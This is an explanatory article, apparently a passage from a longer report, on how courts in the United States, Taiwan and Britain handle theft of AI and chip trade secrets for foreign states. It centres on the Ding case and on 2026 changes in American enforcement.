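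Prosecutors had faced the same difficulty before in northern California. They accused two chip engineers, Lan Lee and Yuefei Ge, of stealing designs for a start-up that sought money from a Chinese government research programme. In 2009 a jury acquitted them on some counts and couldn't agree on the rest. The judge in that case also distinguished between wanting to benefit a government and wanting to receive a benefit from it.

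Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, Adams and Brown (2026), both lawyers in private practice, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he was acting for a state. A state that wants to hide its role might therefore find an amateurish recruit useful, although nothing published suggests that anyone recruited Ding. He seems to have approached the investors and the talent programme himself.

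#### The sentence and the appeal

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Staying under a year may matter to a Chinese citizen, because American immigration law can treat a theft sentence of a year or more much more severely.

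Ding is appealing against his conviction. The government can also appeal against an acquittal of this kind, because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. In August the Justice Department hadn't said whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the sanctions don't fill the gap in the criminal case.

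As of 20 August, Ding has been convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets but acquitted of economic espionage. Many web pages still describe him as a convicted spy. The Justice Department's January announcement does so in its headline, and FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) says he stole the technology on behalf of the Chinese government. Both were accurate about the verdict when they were published.

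### Taiwan prosecutes the missing permit

Taiwanese prosecutors often don't have to prove that a foreign state is involved, which American prosecutors failed to do. When a mainland Chinese company secretly runs a research office in Taiwan, they need to prove only that the company operates it and has no permit, even if the engineers took no secrets and the Chinese government didn't know about them. The authorities know which companies have permits, and bank transfers, payroll records and work messages can show who runs the office.

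Theft requires much more proof than unlicensed operation. Prosecutors have to identify the secret, show that the owner protected it, and prove that a particular person took it. If an engineer explained the secret in a meeting, there may be no file to find. As a result, prosecutors in Hsinchu bring charges in about 70% of the unlicensed-operation cases they handle, but in about 20% of the theft cases.

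These figures are not conviction rates, and the gap between them may exaggerate how much harder theft is to prove. Investigators choose which offices to raid and can wait until they have good evidence, but theft cases often begin when a company complains about someone who has just left, and some of those complaints will be mistaken.

In 2022 Taiwan raised the maximum prison sentence for operating without permission from one year to three, with a criminal fine of up to NT$15 million (about $480,000). The much larger fines sometimes quoted are administrative penalties for unapproved Chinese investment. The same reforms made economic espionage a crime when it involves "national core key technologies", which the government lists and which include advanced chipmaking. Anyone who steals secrets about these technologies for China or another foreign state, or for an organisation controlled by such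 a state, faces five to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3.2 million).

Taiwan also has an offence between ordinary theft and espionage. Stealing a trade secret normally carries up to five years in prison, but one to ten if the thief intended to use it abroad, including in mainland China. For the longer sentence, prosecutors have to prove that intent, but not who would benefit. Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing would have been strong evidence of it.

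A conviction for operating without a permit doesn't show whether a government directed the company. American prosecutors usually couldn't bring this charge, because the United States has no general rule requiring Chinese companies to get permission to open an AI laboratory.

### Britain's "foreign power condition"

Britain's National Security Act 2023 deals with cut-outs more directly. It made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority if the case meets the Act's "foreign power condition", which can be met in two ways.

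The first way is to show that the person acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knew this or ought reasonably to have known it from what else they knew. Conduct counts if the foreign power instigated, directed, paid for or collaborated in it. The link can be indirect, and the Act gives the example of a link through one or more companies. The second way is to show that the person intended to benefit a foreign power, in which case prosecutors don't have to say which one.

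Suppose an engineer in London sells unpublished training notes to a consultancy that refuses to name its client, pays from strangers' accounts and keeps asking about government contracts. In an American economic espionage trial, he could say that he never knew a government was involved, but in Britain prosecutors could argue that he should have realised. The jury would have to judge this from what he actually knew, which gives some protection to people deceived by a clever recruiter. Even so, the warning signs may look more obvious to jurors in hindsight than they did to him at the time.

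Under the British Act, prosecutors must still prove that a foreign power was behind the consultancy, unless the engineer meant to benefit one. Shared servers and invented executives wouldn't be enough. Ding might well have escaped under the British Act too, since the judge found no government connection among his colleagues and no intention to benefit China.

The 2023 Act fixed one weakness in the old law by no longer requiring the foreign power to be an enemy. Prosecutors had charged Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry with spying for China under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which covered information useful to "an enemy". Both denied it. The case collapsed in September 2025 because, prosecutors said, the government hadn't supplied the evidence they needed that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.

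British prosecutors have used the Act, but the best-known cases have little to do with technology. Dylan Earl pleaded guilty over an arson attack on a London warehouse, carried out for Russia's Wagner Group. In 2025 a jury convicted Howard Phillips of assisting Russian intelligence, although the "Russians" he met were undercover British officers. No prosecution for the trade-secret offence seems to be public, so it is unclear how a court would apply "ought reasonably to know" to an AI researcher.

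### American enforcement in 2026

The American offences stayed the same in 2026, but the government reorganised the people who enforce them. In February 2023, a year after ending the China Initiative, the Justice Department set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the Commerce Department to keep advanced technology from hostile states. Its teams, in more than ten cities, brought together prosecutors, who handle theft cases, and the officials who enforce export controls. This helps when a case involves both a stolen design and a shipment of chips.

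The New York Times reported on 2 December that the Trump administration had disbanded the Strike Force. According to IANS, a subheading on the article said the administration "showed little interest" in the problem. The FBI's counterintelligence squads have also been cut deeply. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes this to President Trump and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, prioritising violent crime and immigration.

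The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, presents protecting American AI as part of winning a contest with rivals, and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence with the companies, stage mock attacks with them, help vet staff and improve security at data centres. They may also give technical support like that available to defence contractors.

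That could help with the problem in Ding's case, at least indirectly. If an intelligence agency tells a company who is behind a recruiter, the company can warn its staff before anyone takes anything. But the memorandum does not require companies to report approaches. It also does not specify what agencies may tell an employer about an individual, or what an employee can do if the information is wrong. Under its final section, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

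Outside experts have mostly commented on other parts of the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the agencies depend on computers and models built by private companies. That may be one reason the memorandum offers companies help instead of giving them orders.

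On 5 November the Justice Department launched its Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the similarly named Strike Force. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to the White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Trump announced the White House force in October, after ordering federal agencies in late September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the White House body (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

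The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Task Force would ensure that critical technologies "are not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Its announced targets include foreign states and the people they sponsor, criminal organisations, and companies or individuals who commit fraud (J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Most of this concerns people who misuse AI, so although the stated aim of safeguarding the technology could cover theft from AI companies, it is unclear whether the Task Force will take over the Strike Force's work.

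The task force also has other duties. Dirty Static's *Government Renames AI, Launches Task Force* (2026), an article on a small technology site, says it has absorbed an older group that challenges state AI laws in court. The article also says the department announced no new offence. Prosecutors who suspect a foreign state of recruiting an AI researcher will therefore still have to prove what that researcher intended or knew.

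Any effect of these changes on prosecutions will take time to appear. Google discovered Ding's copying in December 2023, prosecutors charged him three months later, and he was sentenced in September 2026. Some of the cases that reach court in 2027 will come from investigations that began before the Strike Force closed.
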